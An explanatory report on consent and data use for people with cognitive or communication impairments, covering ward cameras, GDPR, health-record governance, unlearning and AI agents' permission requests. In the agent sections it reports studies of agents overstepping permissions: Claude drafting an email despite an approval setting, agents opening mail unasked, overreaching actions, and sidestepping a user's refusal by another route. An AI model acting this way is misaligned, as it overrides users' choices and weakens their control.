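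In February 2025, NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* set out eight principles for all NHS-funded services. Under these principles, clinicians should consider whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way to care for a patient. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague because they neither stop the roll-out nor oblige hospitals to act. The next day, Rethink Mental Illness updated *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) to call for a pause until hospitals could show that they followed the principles. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the Essex deaths inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend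 Oxevision Suspension*.

Probably few patients on a locked ward can consent freely to a camera. A patient may worry that refusing will look like a symptom or delay her discharge. She can refuse in practice only if staff can turn off the camera in her room and check on her in person instead. If she lacks capacity, staff in England generally have to decide in her best interests, and the Mental Capacity Act requires them to consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. A patient can also express dissent clearly through her actions, such as by going to sleep in the corridor to get away from a camera.

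A patient who is glad that someone checks her breathing by video at night hasn't agreed to let a company use the footage to develop software. A hospital should ask her about that use separately, preferably when she is well and about to leave, because she then has less reason to fear that her answer will affect her care.

Residential care services in Ireland will have to declare where they use CCTV and why, according to *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (Michael, 2026). A code from the country's Mental Health Commission and guidance from its Data Protection Commission also require services to review the technology they already have. Residents and their families can learn from a declaration what they might object to, but they still need someone who will listen if they do.

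### Consent and its alternatives under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions for consent to the use of personal data in the European Union, and the UK kept a similar law when it left. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person has to make a statement or take some clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company must ask in plain language, be able to prove that the person agreed, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit.

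A person who answers by pointing at a symbol board can meet these conditions as well as someone who signs. The GDPR sets an age below which a parent must agree for a child who uses online services, but it has no equivalent rule for adults who lack capacity. National law determines who, if anyone, can consent for them.

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. A university may instead rely on needing the data for a task in the public interest, and a company on its "legitimate interests" if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI on personal data. Health data needs a further justification, and scientific research can provide one if the law allows it and the researchers have suitable safeguards.

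Much health research uses these alternatives because the GDPR's rules on consent are hard to apply to it. A patient who depends on a hospital may not feel free to refuse its request. A study of old records may involve millions of people, some of whom have moved or died. Researchers often can't say in advance exactly what they will look for. If everyone could withdraw halfway through a study, nobody could check the results later.

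People who sign a consent form can be confused when the legal basis for storing their data is something other than consent. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability signs a form agreeing to be interviewed for a university study. The university may store his answers on the basis of the public interest. If he withdraws, the interviews stop, but the researchers may keep what he has already told them. An easy-read notice should tell him this before he starts.

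### What replaces consent for health records

When researchers don't ask each patient for consent, other people review the research on the patients' behalf. An ethics committee considers whether the study is worthwhile and treats people fairly. A data-access committee or public body then decides whether the researchers need the records they requested and who may see them. Staff remove names and other direct identifiers, and the researchers often have to work inside a secure analysis environment, a computer system that lets them study the records but not take them away. Before any results leave the system, someone checks that they don't identify an individual. For example, the checker would reject a table showing that one 34-year-old with Down syndrome lives in a particular village.

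England's OpenSAFELY system goes further by showing researchers only the results of their analysis. They write their program using made-up data, and the system runs it on the real GP records without moving them. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *How conversations with patients, carers and healthcare professionals are helping us* (2026) describes a planned OpenSAFELY study of why people with a learning disability and epilepsy have worse health and more avoidable deaths. The study may show, for example, whether a particular medicine is linked to deaths.

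A secure environment is a stronger safeguard than the Speech Accessibility Project's agreement, which relies on 65 organisations to look after their copies. But it works better for tables than for AI models. A checker can read a table of death rates, but can't tell whether a model has memorised part of someone's record by looking at the numbers inside it, of which there may be billions. Someone has to test for this before the model leaves the secure environment, for instance by trying to get it to reproduce records from its training data.

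### Opt-outs in Europe, England and the United States

The European Health Data Space is an EU system for sharing health records across borders for care and for secondary use. The regulation that created it came into force in March 2025, but most of the rules on secondary use will not apply until March 2029. Researchers and companies can then apply to a public body in each country for a permit. They may use records to train and test AI for health or care, but not for advertising, setting insurance premiums or making decisions that harm the people concerned. They must work in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results.

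People will be able to opt out of this secondary use without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. Opting out won't affect projects that already have a permit. Countries may also let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out for certain important purposes, under strict conditions. Opting out therefore gives people less control than refusing consent would, because they have to act first and some uses of their records may still continue.

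Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use the national data opt-out to stop their confidential information being used for research and planning, with exceptions such as uses the law requires. The opt-out doesn't apply to care, to studies the person has agreed to join, or to data that no longer identifies anyone. When researchers want to use confidential records without consent, an independent group advises on whether the study is in the public interest and whether asking patients would be impractical. Patients can also fill in a separate form asking their GP practice not to share their records for purposes other than their care, and many people without any impairment would struggle to explain how the two opt-outs differ.

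The US has no national opt-out. Under the federal health privacy rule (HIPAA), researchers normally need a patient's written authorisation to use identifiable records, but a review board can waive this if the risk to privacy is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical. They need no permission to use de-identified records. One way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints, which is easier to do with a list of prescriptions than with a recording. The rule covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that collects voices through its own app.

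| | European Health Data Space | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route without individual consent | A permit from a public body | Approval after independent advice | A review board's waiver, or de-identified records |
| Can a person opt out? | Yes, with possible national exceptions | Yes, for confidential patient information | No national opt-out |
| Who can act for an adult who lacks capacity? | National law decides | Someone with power of attorney or a court-appointed deputy | A personal representative can sign or refuse an authorisation, if researchers need one |

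In England, a person needs formal authority to opt another adult out of NHS data sharing. Even a mother who has cared for her adult son all his life can't opt him out without it, and many parents never apply to a court for it. If he can't make the choice himself, his records are included by default. Letting any relative opt him out would be unwise, because the family may know little about his views and may exclude him from research that could help him. But the NHS could let someone who knows him report that he objects, and have a trained person look into it. People who can decide for themselves may only need help using the website.

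### Whether good governance can replace a person's say

The strongest reason for using records without individual consent is that it includes people who can't consent. Suppose a study covers 1,000 people with intellectual disability, 200 of whom can't consent. In one year, 10 of those 200 die and 8 of the other 800 do. The true death rate is 1.8%, but a study limited to people who can consent would find 1%. It would miss more than half of the deaths, in the group where investigation is most needed. A model trained only on the records of people who can consent would tend to underestimate the danger to those who can't.

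Requiring consent also creates the most work for people who find consenting hardest. A woman with aphasia might have to get through a form, an assessment and a meeting with a proxy for every study that would use her blood-pressure readings. If researchers never see her name and can't export her record, agreeing by mistake does her little harm, and the consent process may be worse for her than the use of her data.

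A disability-rights advocate could object that other people have long made decisions about disabled people for reasons that sounded sensible at the time. A committee may consider a study harmless because none of its members would mind it. People with intellectual disability might mind a great deal if a council used the results to argue that they need fewer hours of support, even if nobody could identify them in the data. An opt-out doesn't help much, since removing one person's record makes no difference to the result, and people can't object if they never learn that researchers use their records.

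The Bennett Institute's planning event in Cornwall suggests how people can have a say in a study without individual consent. People with a learning disability and their families wanted the researchers to look beyond deaths and life expectancy, because they cared more about quality of life. They also warned that GP records leave out diagnoses and medicines, and that doctors sometimes blame a symptom on the disability and miss the real cause. A consent form would have let them say yes or no to the study but not improve it. The people at one event can't represent everyone with epilepsy and a learning disability, and those who attend such meetings are probably among the easier to reach.

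Research on health records seems acceptable without individual consent when it addresses the health or care of people like those in the records, keeps the data in a secure environment and gives people with impairments real influence over the research questions. People should also be able to opt out by phone or in person, with a supporter if they want one. Commercial use of voice recordings should require each speaker's agreement as well as governance, because a developer can ask each speaker, the recordings can identify them, and a company may profit from the result. The argument for inclusion is a reason to spend more on mentors.

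### Permissions that change over time

Nobody can foresee every later use of their data. In 2015, Jane Kaye and colleagues described a response to this problem called "dynamic consent", in which people use a website or app to see who is using their data, answer new requests and change earlier choices. For example, a woman might allow her recordings to be used for speech recognition now, refuse a request to use them to create synthetic voices next year, and later stop sharing them with companies.

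This suits people whose condition changes, but it can involve a lot of messages. Someone with memory problems may forget the password, the website and even that she made a recording. She would do better with three or four broad choices, a yearly reminder in the format she prefers and a named person to call. With her permission, a supporter could get the same reminders.

The designer also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer. If the project deletes her data, people with poor memories will gradually disappear from the dataset. If it treats silence as agreement, asking her serves hardly any purpose. A reasonable compromise is to continue the uses she has already allowed but start no new kind of use until she says yes. If she has lost capacity in the meantime, the project can consult her proxy and any decisions she made earlier.

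Letting people choose some uses of their data doesn't help if the important uses are mandatory. HeardAI's *Research Participant Information and Consent Form*, from a Michigan State University project for people who stutter or speak differently in other ways, has separate boxes for public demonstrations and research databases, but all participants have to accept commercial use and sharing with third parties. The form mentions voice synthesis only in a later paragraph on privacy, although it is the use many speakers would most want to know about. Participants also can't withdraw after submitting their recordings.

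### Why deleting a recording does not change a trained model

HeardAI's form justifies this refusal by saying that the recordings become part of datasets and models and can't feasibly be separated from them. This reason is stronger for models than for datasets. The Speech Accessibility Project gives each speaker a code, and when a speaker withdraws, it emails the organisations that use the data and tells them to remove that speaker. HeardAI could keep a similar code, although its recordings would then be less anonymous. It does warn people of this refusal before they submit anything.

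The Speech Accessibility Project's offer is also limited. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues write that researchers agree to leave the person's data out of "any future experiments", but this doesn't require a company to withdraw a recogniser already trained on the recordings.

Even in a very simple model, a developer can't remove the effect of one recording just by reversing the change it made. Suppose the model has a single value, which starts at 10 and moves halfway towards a target set by each recording. A woman's recording has a target of 20, so the value rises by 5 to 15. The next speaker's recording has a target of 5, so the value falls to 10. If the woman then withdraws, the developer might subtract the 5 that her recording added, leaving 5. But without her recording, the value would have gone from 10 to 7.5. Subtraction gives the wrong result because the size of the second change depended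 on the first. A real speech recogniser has at least millions of values and learns from thousands of recordings, many of them several times.

Retraining the model without her speech would work but takes a lot of computing, so in 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that takes less. A developer could divide 1,000 speakers into ten groups, train a separate model on each group and combine the models' answers. When one speaker leaves, the developer has to retrain only the model that used her speech. But each model is trained on only a tenth of the speakers, which is a serious drawback for rare kinds of speech. Other methods try to adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on her speech, but it is hard to prove that they have worked.

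If someone withdraws consent after a model has been trained on her speech, the strength of her claim to removal depends on what the model does. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, and one speaker among a thousand usually leaves only a slight trace in it. A model that generates speech might be able to imitate her, so her claim is much stronger. The law on how to treat the two is unsettled. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and the European Data Protection Board's opinion leaves regulators to judge case by case whether a model still contains personal data. US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without properly obtained consent. That was a penalty for deceiving people, so someone who agreed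 to an honest request and later changed her mind can't count on the same remedy.

Developers can still offer workable withdrawal. They could wait a month before training on a new recording, so that anyone who changes their mind in that time can withdraw it completely. If someone withdraws later, they could promise to delete the file, tell every organisation that has a copy, and leave it out of the next model. A company that retrains its speech recogniser every spring can put the deadline on the easy-read sheet: "Tell us before 1 March and the new computer program will not learn from your voice."

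## How an AI agent asks its user for permission

Someone who gives recordings to a company may only have to agree once, but an AI agent may have to keep asking its user for permission. Suppose a woman with early dementia asks her agent to book a taxi to a hospital appointment. The agent may need to read her calendar, open an email from the hospital and pay the taxi firm. Asking for a taxi doesn't give the agent permission to read the rest of her email or spend £60.

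### From first access to revocation

An agent usually asks for access when its user connects an account or folder. The user may then set standing rules for what the agent can do without asking again. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked every time an action needed permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. In agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, ChatGPT had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

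The woman may forget that she gave the agent access to her email for one taxi ride. If she chose "Always allow", no later prompt will remind her. That option is tempting for anyone who finds prompts tiring, so the people who struggle most with them may give the broadest permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that some programming agents, such as Copilot CLI and Codex, distinguish between approving one action and approving a whole session or longer. An agent for everyday tasks could offer permissions that last for "just this trip" or "until Friday".

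Settings don't always work as their names suggest. Michael and Roesner told Claude to ask before drafting emails, but it drafted one without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" because she knows she makes mistakes would lose that check without noticing.

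Developers' documentation also often leaves users unsure how an agent's controls are set. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for 30 AI products in October 2026. Of the 28 products that could have a setting to require approval before the agent acts, 19 had one documented. Across all the controls in the audit, the documentation gave the default only 40% of the time. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where an AI classifier approves actions instead of the user. This spares people many prompts, but they need to know that the classifier is deciding for them.

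A slow reader may not have time to read and answer a permission prompt before it disappears. If a 60-word prompt disappears after 30 seconds, she has to read 120 words a minute just to finish it, with no time left to think. What the agent does when time runs out matters more than the time limit. If it abandons the booking, she can ask again, but if it treats her silence as a yes, it makes the booking while she is still reading.

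Wording can also push people towards saying yes. "Continue" sounds more attractive than "Cancel and lose your taxi", especially to someone who tends to agree. The name of the technology can change people's reactions too. In the pilot study for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), older adults with memory problems tended to dislike "AI" and "agents" but were more open to the same scenarios about a "bot".

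Refusing may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the task. If the woman refuses to let it open the hospital's email, it might get the same details from her calendar. She may not mind, but if she wanted to keep the appointment private, the agent has ignored her refusal. It should ask what she objects to before looking for the details elsewhere.

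Afterwards, a record can help her remember what the agent did. It should list important actions in everyday language, such as "I paid £18 for a taxi", because technical commands would be useless to her. But a detailed record shows anyone who opens it that she booked the same taxi three times. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that such records can become surveillance. She should be able to see the record without automatically sharing it with her family.

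Taking permission back can be harder than giving it. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access they had granted to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them. Someone with a poor memory might well reopen an old session to find out what she was doing. Kochar and colleagues found a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state in only 11 of 28 products. Only six of the 21 academic proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

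### How often people approve too much

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which agents tried to do more than their tasks required. Participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). At that rate, someone who got five such requests would have about a 92% chance of approving at least one, assuming the decisions were independent.

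Standing rules that participants wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual prompts did in the initial sample of 94 people, though only 16 people were in the group with rules. In the full sample, people with rules also accepted 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Their rules had already determined which actions they saw, so this doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless. The results do suggest that asking a user to write good rules once is no substitute for checking high-stakes actions later.

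The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they grew less careful and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where users had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompts didn't make clear what the action would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

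None of these studies focused on people with cognitive or communication impairments. The results probably understate the problem for people who read slowly or tend to agree, but only testing could show by how much.

Prompt fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what someone wants. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed about 200 US adults on hypothetical requests, aiming to automate permission decisions. If a user approves requests just to make the prompts go away, a system that learns from her answers will learn to approve requests for her. It would then have less reason to ask her, leaving her fewer chances to correct it.

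### When people want an agent to step in

There is little research on what people with cognitive impairment want from agents, and much of it relies on hypothetical scenarios. Chang and colleagues showed storyboards of imagined agents to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine older people with memory problems, each joined by a relative who cared for them. Only one of the nine had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment.

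The healthy group generally wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed instructions. People with memory problems wanted it to do more, such as point out mistakes they might not notice. One man said that if he often overspent, his children would need to know. A woman suggested naming the agent in her legal paperwork so that it could defend her wishes when she no longer could. But another woman worried that her children could ask it how she had been driving. Several carers wanted the final say themselves, but an agent can't do much to defend a person's wishes against their family if the family controls it.

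In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment experienced real AI health and chat apps, though not agents that act for their users. They interviewed 31 of these people directly and relied on relatives or doctors for the other 14. A man with mild impairment couldn't change the time of a reminder because the app required a second person's face scan. Another man objected when an app kept telling him to consult his family: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

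Doctors and relatives tended to value these checks, and one doctor liked that somebody would be accountable. The case for using checks to protect people is strong when a wrong setting could make someone miss essential medicine, but much weaker for a reminder to watch a television programme. An app that requires a face scan for both does not distinguish between these levels of risk.

A safeguard can also stop someone without helping her decide. One woman stopped when she saw a warning that she should leave a matter to her family, although she didn't fully understand the warning. A company that counted how many people heeded its warnings would record this as a success.

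People with severe impairment appeared to have fewer complaints, but Meng and colleagues point out that they may have lost the ability to object, lowered their expectations or left the difficult parts to carers. One carer said that a woman did whatever she was told. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. His view is a good reason to simplify his prompts, but not to give someone with a milder impairment the same limited information.

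Parents of adults with intellectual disability described a more flexible approach. For *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents from 13 families, but not the adults themselves. Parents often prompted a task, helped with it and then checked the result. As their son or daughter learned, the parents tried to prompt less and allow harmless mistakes. One parent was surprised to find that their son could cook a pizza without help. Another, whose son had stopped taking his medicine and had dangerous test results, went back to checking every day.

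An agent could likewise let a user order the wrong biscuits but check before they cancel their medicine. Parents admitted they sometimes took over because they were in a hurry. An agent doesn't need to rush, so it could wait while the user works out what they want.

### Making permission easier to give or refuse

No trials seem to have tested the following remedies in agents used by people with cognitive impairments. Interviews or evidence from other kinds of consent partly support some of them.

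| Remedy | Taxi example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time | "Is 10:15 right?" Then, "Can I pay £18?" | Some of Meng and colleagues' participants liked step-by-step questions, but others found them exhausting |
| Reversible default | If she doesn't answer, the agent pays nothing and saves the details | Kochar and colleagues built a prototype that declines if the user is absent, but did not test it on users |
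| Delay before a costly step | The agent waits an hour before paying for a ride she can't cancel | Proposal |
| Saying the plan back | The agent states the day, time and price, then asks her which day the taxi will come | Researchers use similar checks for consent to studies |
| A chosen person who can't overrule her | Her friend gets a message about any payment over £100 | Proposal; Chang and colleagues' participants both wanted and feared such reports |

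Using every remedy for every action would burden users too much. A woman with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that accessibility features had become barriers because they turned tasks she could do alone into many steps. An agent should therefore ask only about actions that cost a lot, reveal something private or can't be undone. How often it asks also depends on its default settings. In Kochar and colleagues' prototype for booking a trip, four of the agent's six actions went ahead without the user's approval under the platform's defaults. When the user's own preferences applied, the agent had to ask about anything she hadn't explicitly allowed.

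A user can also approve several small actions that together do something she never wanted. She might let the agent read a hospital letter and later let it message her neighbour Anne, without realising that the message will include her diagnosis. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a prompt that links the current action to earlier ones and explains their combined consequence. This would suit someone who has forgotten the earlier steps, if the explanation is as short as "This will tell Anne about your illness."

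Delaying a purchase gives the user time to reconsider, but she may forget about it before it goes through. The agent should remind her what it is about to buy and make cancelling as easy as confirming. A delay may also mean that the last cheap ticket sells out. She could decide in advance which purchases should wait, perhaps with help from a supporter.

The case for letting a relative block payments is strongest when a fraudster is on the phone telling her to hurry. A message to her friend is little use if the money has already gone, but delaying the payment as well would give the friend time to call her and still leave the decision with her. Some people will still send the money, and anyone who wants stronger protection could choose a spending limit beforehand. The agent should send these messages sparingly, because one carer in Chang and colleagues' study said frequent alerts would add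 to her stress.

### Whether an agent should infer impairment

An agent could adapt without being asked if it detected that someone repeated questions, lost track of tasks or took a long time to answer. This could help people who don't realise that their memory is getting worse, and those who can't find the right setting. Several participants with memory problems in Chang and colleagues' study wanted an agent to tell them about a decline they might not notice.

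But the same behaviour can have many causes. Someone may repeat herself because the speech recogniser misheard her, or write short messages because typing is painful. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users have a cognitive impairment, and a detector identifies 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people with an impairment and 95 without, so about two thirds of the people it flagged would have no impairment. Simpler prompts would do those 95 people little harm, but a lock that only a relative could open would seriously intrude on them.

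An inference can also reveal something the user chose not to tell anyone. One of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes shows how eight ordinary searches, including one on the side effects of a diabetes drug, could produce a profile of someone's health, money and housing. Another shows an assistant recording what a user deletes, how long she pauses and how often she rewrites a sentence. A company could use similar signs, which the user never knowingly supplied, to guess whether she has dementia.

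For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled US adults about AI assistants that remember what users tell them. One participant reported a cognitive disability. Seven participants welcomed the memory feature because they didn't have to keep explaining their needs. But assistants also used stored facts where they didn't apply. One ended every reminder to drink water by saying that caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another attributed a client's information to the participant who was researching it. Similarly, an agent might label a woman as having dementia because she often asks about her mother's dementia.

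Users may not know what an assistant has stored. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. Of the users, 35% had health information in memory. One interviewee wondered whether a company had rejected them for an internship because of what it had learned through its AI assistant. There is no evidence that it did, but a user who fears this may stop asking for help.

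Settings that the user chooses avoid most of these problems. Many of Taheri and colleagues' participants told assistants what they needed without naming a diagnosis. An agent can offer everyone options such as "Ask me one thing at a time" or "Read questions aloud", and it needs only the user's choice. But the people who need these options most may be least able to find them. Even an interviewee who was used to working with technology complained that memory settings were several clicks deep.

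An agent could therefore offer help when someone has trouble, without inferring the cause. If a user asks the same question three times, it might say, "Would you like shorter questions?" If the user agrees, the agent can save that preference without recording any guess about dementia. Taheri and colleagues similarly propose showing people what an assistant has inferred about them and letting them confirm, correct or discard it, though few of their interviews are relevant to this proposal.

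Kochar and colleagues note that blocking storage doesn't stop a general-purpose model from making an inference while it answers. A rule against noticing signs of impairment would therefore be hard to enforce. A more practical rule would limit what the agent does with its guess. The agent could offer the woman a simpler prompt, but it couldn't share its guess with her daughter, tighten her permissions or stop asking for her approval unless she had chosen that beforehand.

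## Whether an AI agent may agree on its user's behalf

Once a user has given an agent permission to act, others may ask the agent for things that only the user can grant. Suppose Ray, who has early dementia, asks his agent to register him with an online pharmacy so his repeat prescriptions come by post. The pharmacy asks him to accept its terms of sale and optional cookies, share his medical records and join a research project. If the agent agrees to any of these without checking with Ray, it is giving delegated consent.

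### Explaining, recommending, passing on and deciding

When the pharmacy requests Ray's records, an agent could explain the request, recommend an answer, pass on his answer, or decide for him under a standing instruction such as "Share my records with anyone who supplies my medicine."

An agent has the least power when it only passes on Ray's answer, because it can change that answer only by mishearing him. An agent that explains or recommends still leaves the answer to Ray, but it can change what he says by omitting a fact, as a hurried care worker can. When Ray gives a standing instruction, he decides before he knows who will ask, and the agent judges whether each request fits. "Anyone who supplies my medicine" clearly covers the pharmacy, but it is unclear whether it covers the delivery firm or a company that analyses the pharmacy's orders. Whenever the agent has to interpret the instruction,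 it makes part of the decision itself.

An agent can also change roles without telling its user. For example, an agent that reports "I've accepted the recommended settings" has made a recommendation and then followed it.

### How privacy assistants decide

Privacy assistants are programs that help people with choices about their data or make those choices for them. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes one that would handle consent requests on websites. It would choose a profile for each user based on their answers to a few initial questions about how much they know and care about privacy. A user with an "unconcerned" profile might accept cookies that measure visits to news sites, while a "fundamentalist" would refuse all tracking by other companies.

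When a website asks for consent, a language model would read the privacy policy and work out who wants which data and why. The assistant would estimate how reliable its reading is, for example by checking whether repeated readings agree. If the case is routine and the reading reliable, it would answer according to the profile. If the policy is vague or the risk is high, it would ask the user and explain what is uncertain. Users could review its reasons and overrule it. It could suggest a different website when even the minimum consent looks too risky. Freiberger has not tested the design.

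Some of these steps would work badly for Ray. If he doesn't understand questions about privacy, he may seem unconcerned, and the assistant would then give away more of his data. The assistant would also ask him to decide the cases the language model found hardest to interpret. Ray needs another option for those, such as having the assistant answer no until he can talk to a supporter.

### Accuracy and acceptance

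The best figures on how accurately a model can predict a user's answer concern permissions, which are not quite the same as consent. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a model that predicted users' answers with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high. Without any record of a user's earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, and one to four examples improved this by 10.8%. The model predicted what people chose, which may differ from what they would have chosen if they had understood the request.

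Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 39 papers on AI privacy assistants and found none that dealt with consent. Only 16 included user tests, and 12 of those tests were of low or very low quality. Of the 24 assistants whose user controls they could classify, only two let users revoke a decision.

Even a small error rate can produce frequent mistakes. If an agent makes 50 choices a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it will make one mistake a day on average. At the 5.6% error rate of the high-confidence predictions, the average would be nearly three. If the errors are independent, an agent with the 2% rate has about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake on any given day. But the errors may not be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood what Ray thinks about sharing data will repeat the mistake on every website.

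*Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025) reports on focus groups with 11 experts and with 26 potential users from a Dutch law faculty. The participants thought a privacy assistant would save time and be harder to manipulate than they were. The potential users also wanted control over it, including explanations, regular reports, a "kill switch" and no automatic decisions without their approval. However, an assistant that asked them to approve every decision would save them little time.

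Participants in another study were more willing to let an agent act alone on data they had already shared. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people in the US storyboards of nine imagined agents. The three agents they ranked highest all managed data that users had already shared, with partial or full autonomy. One of these checked in with users from time to time and changed old sharing choices to match their current wishes. This agent could suit Ray, who may not remember what he has shared. However, neither study set out to recruit people with cognitive impairments, and neither gave people a working agent to try.

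### Whether an agent's click is consent under the GDPR

The GDPR's conditions for consent concern the wishes of the person whose data is processed. Consent passed on by an agent can meet those conditions as well as consent given through a speech device. If a user understands the request and says "Yes, they can see my records", it makes no difference that the agent clicked the button.

A standing instruction is more doubtful as consent, because informed consent requires the person to know at least who wants the data and why. When Ray told his agent to accept cookies that count visitors, he had never heard of this pharmacy. Morel and colleagues conclude that consent "cannot be fully automated", because the GDPR requires the person to take a deliberate action. Freiberger thinks an assistant should support its user's decisions and not act as a "legal proxy".

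On the other side, the GDPR's preamble accepts "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent, and a setting is an instruction given in advance. An agent that reads every policy might also follow Ray's wishes better than he would by clicking. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording how agents keep to terms of use, describes a system that stored which version of its terms each user had accepted. Users spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen, but this shows only that many human clicks are poor consent too.

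How far a standing instruction counts as consent seems to depend on how specific it is. "This pharmacy may count my visits to improve its website" names the company and the purpose, so the agent is only passing on consent Ray has already given, whereas "Accept whatever seems reasonable" names neither. But an instruction specific enough to be valid saves Ray little effort, since he would need a new one for almost every company.

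For health records, a log showing that Ray's software clicked "agree" would not prove that he himself gave explicit consent. According to *Anumati*, the EU's AI Office had published no technical guidance on consent between agents by April 2026.

### Authority and responsibility

In agency law, one person (the principal) can authorise another to make agreements that bind the principal. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience. If the agent goes beyond his instructions, the principal may still have to honour the deal, but can claim compensation from him. An AI agent can't owe duties or pay compensation, so lawyers generally treat it as its user's tool. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no person has reviewed the terms, so such a contract could bind Ray.

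In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on AI agents. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* states that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal data, even if they blame an agent for an error. It gives the example of a person who authorises an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount. It does not settle whether an agent's click can count as its user's consent, but it warns that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, such as being able to use the agent properly without sharing that data.

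The ICO also doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, so it puts much of the responsibility on suppliers. However, it can be unclear which supplier is responsible. If Ray's records end up in the wrong place, the pharmacy, the agent's provider and the developer of the underlying model may all blame one another.

An agent can also weaken the protection that contract law gives someone with dementia. In England, a contract with a person who lacked mental capacity usually stands unless the other side knew or should have known about the incapacity. A pharmacist on the phone might notice that Ray keeps losing track of the conversation, but a form filled in by his agent contains no sign of this, so he may find it harder to get out of the contract.

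Some companies don't want to deal with agents at all. *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes that platforms may want to restrict them for reasons such as security and fraud detection. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. But they see a standard emerging in a US dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that requires the platform's authorisation as well as the user's. A pharmacy that blocks every agent to keep out harmful bots would also shut out Ray if he can't manage its website alone.

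### The EU proposal for automatic consent signals

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simpler way to delegate some of these choices. Browsers would automatically send people's privacy choices to websites, which would have to respect them. According to the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, people could still have given consent for a particular website and purpose, and media companies would have been exempt. In a joint statement, the EU's data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, including through such signals.

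The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council, have removed this plan from their version. The Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that they would also have to let people refuse with one click. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament may adopt its position in February 2027 and could still try to restore the signals, but Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text.

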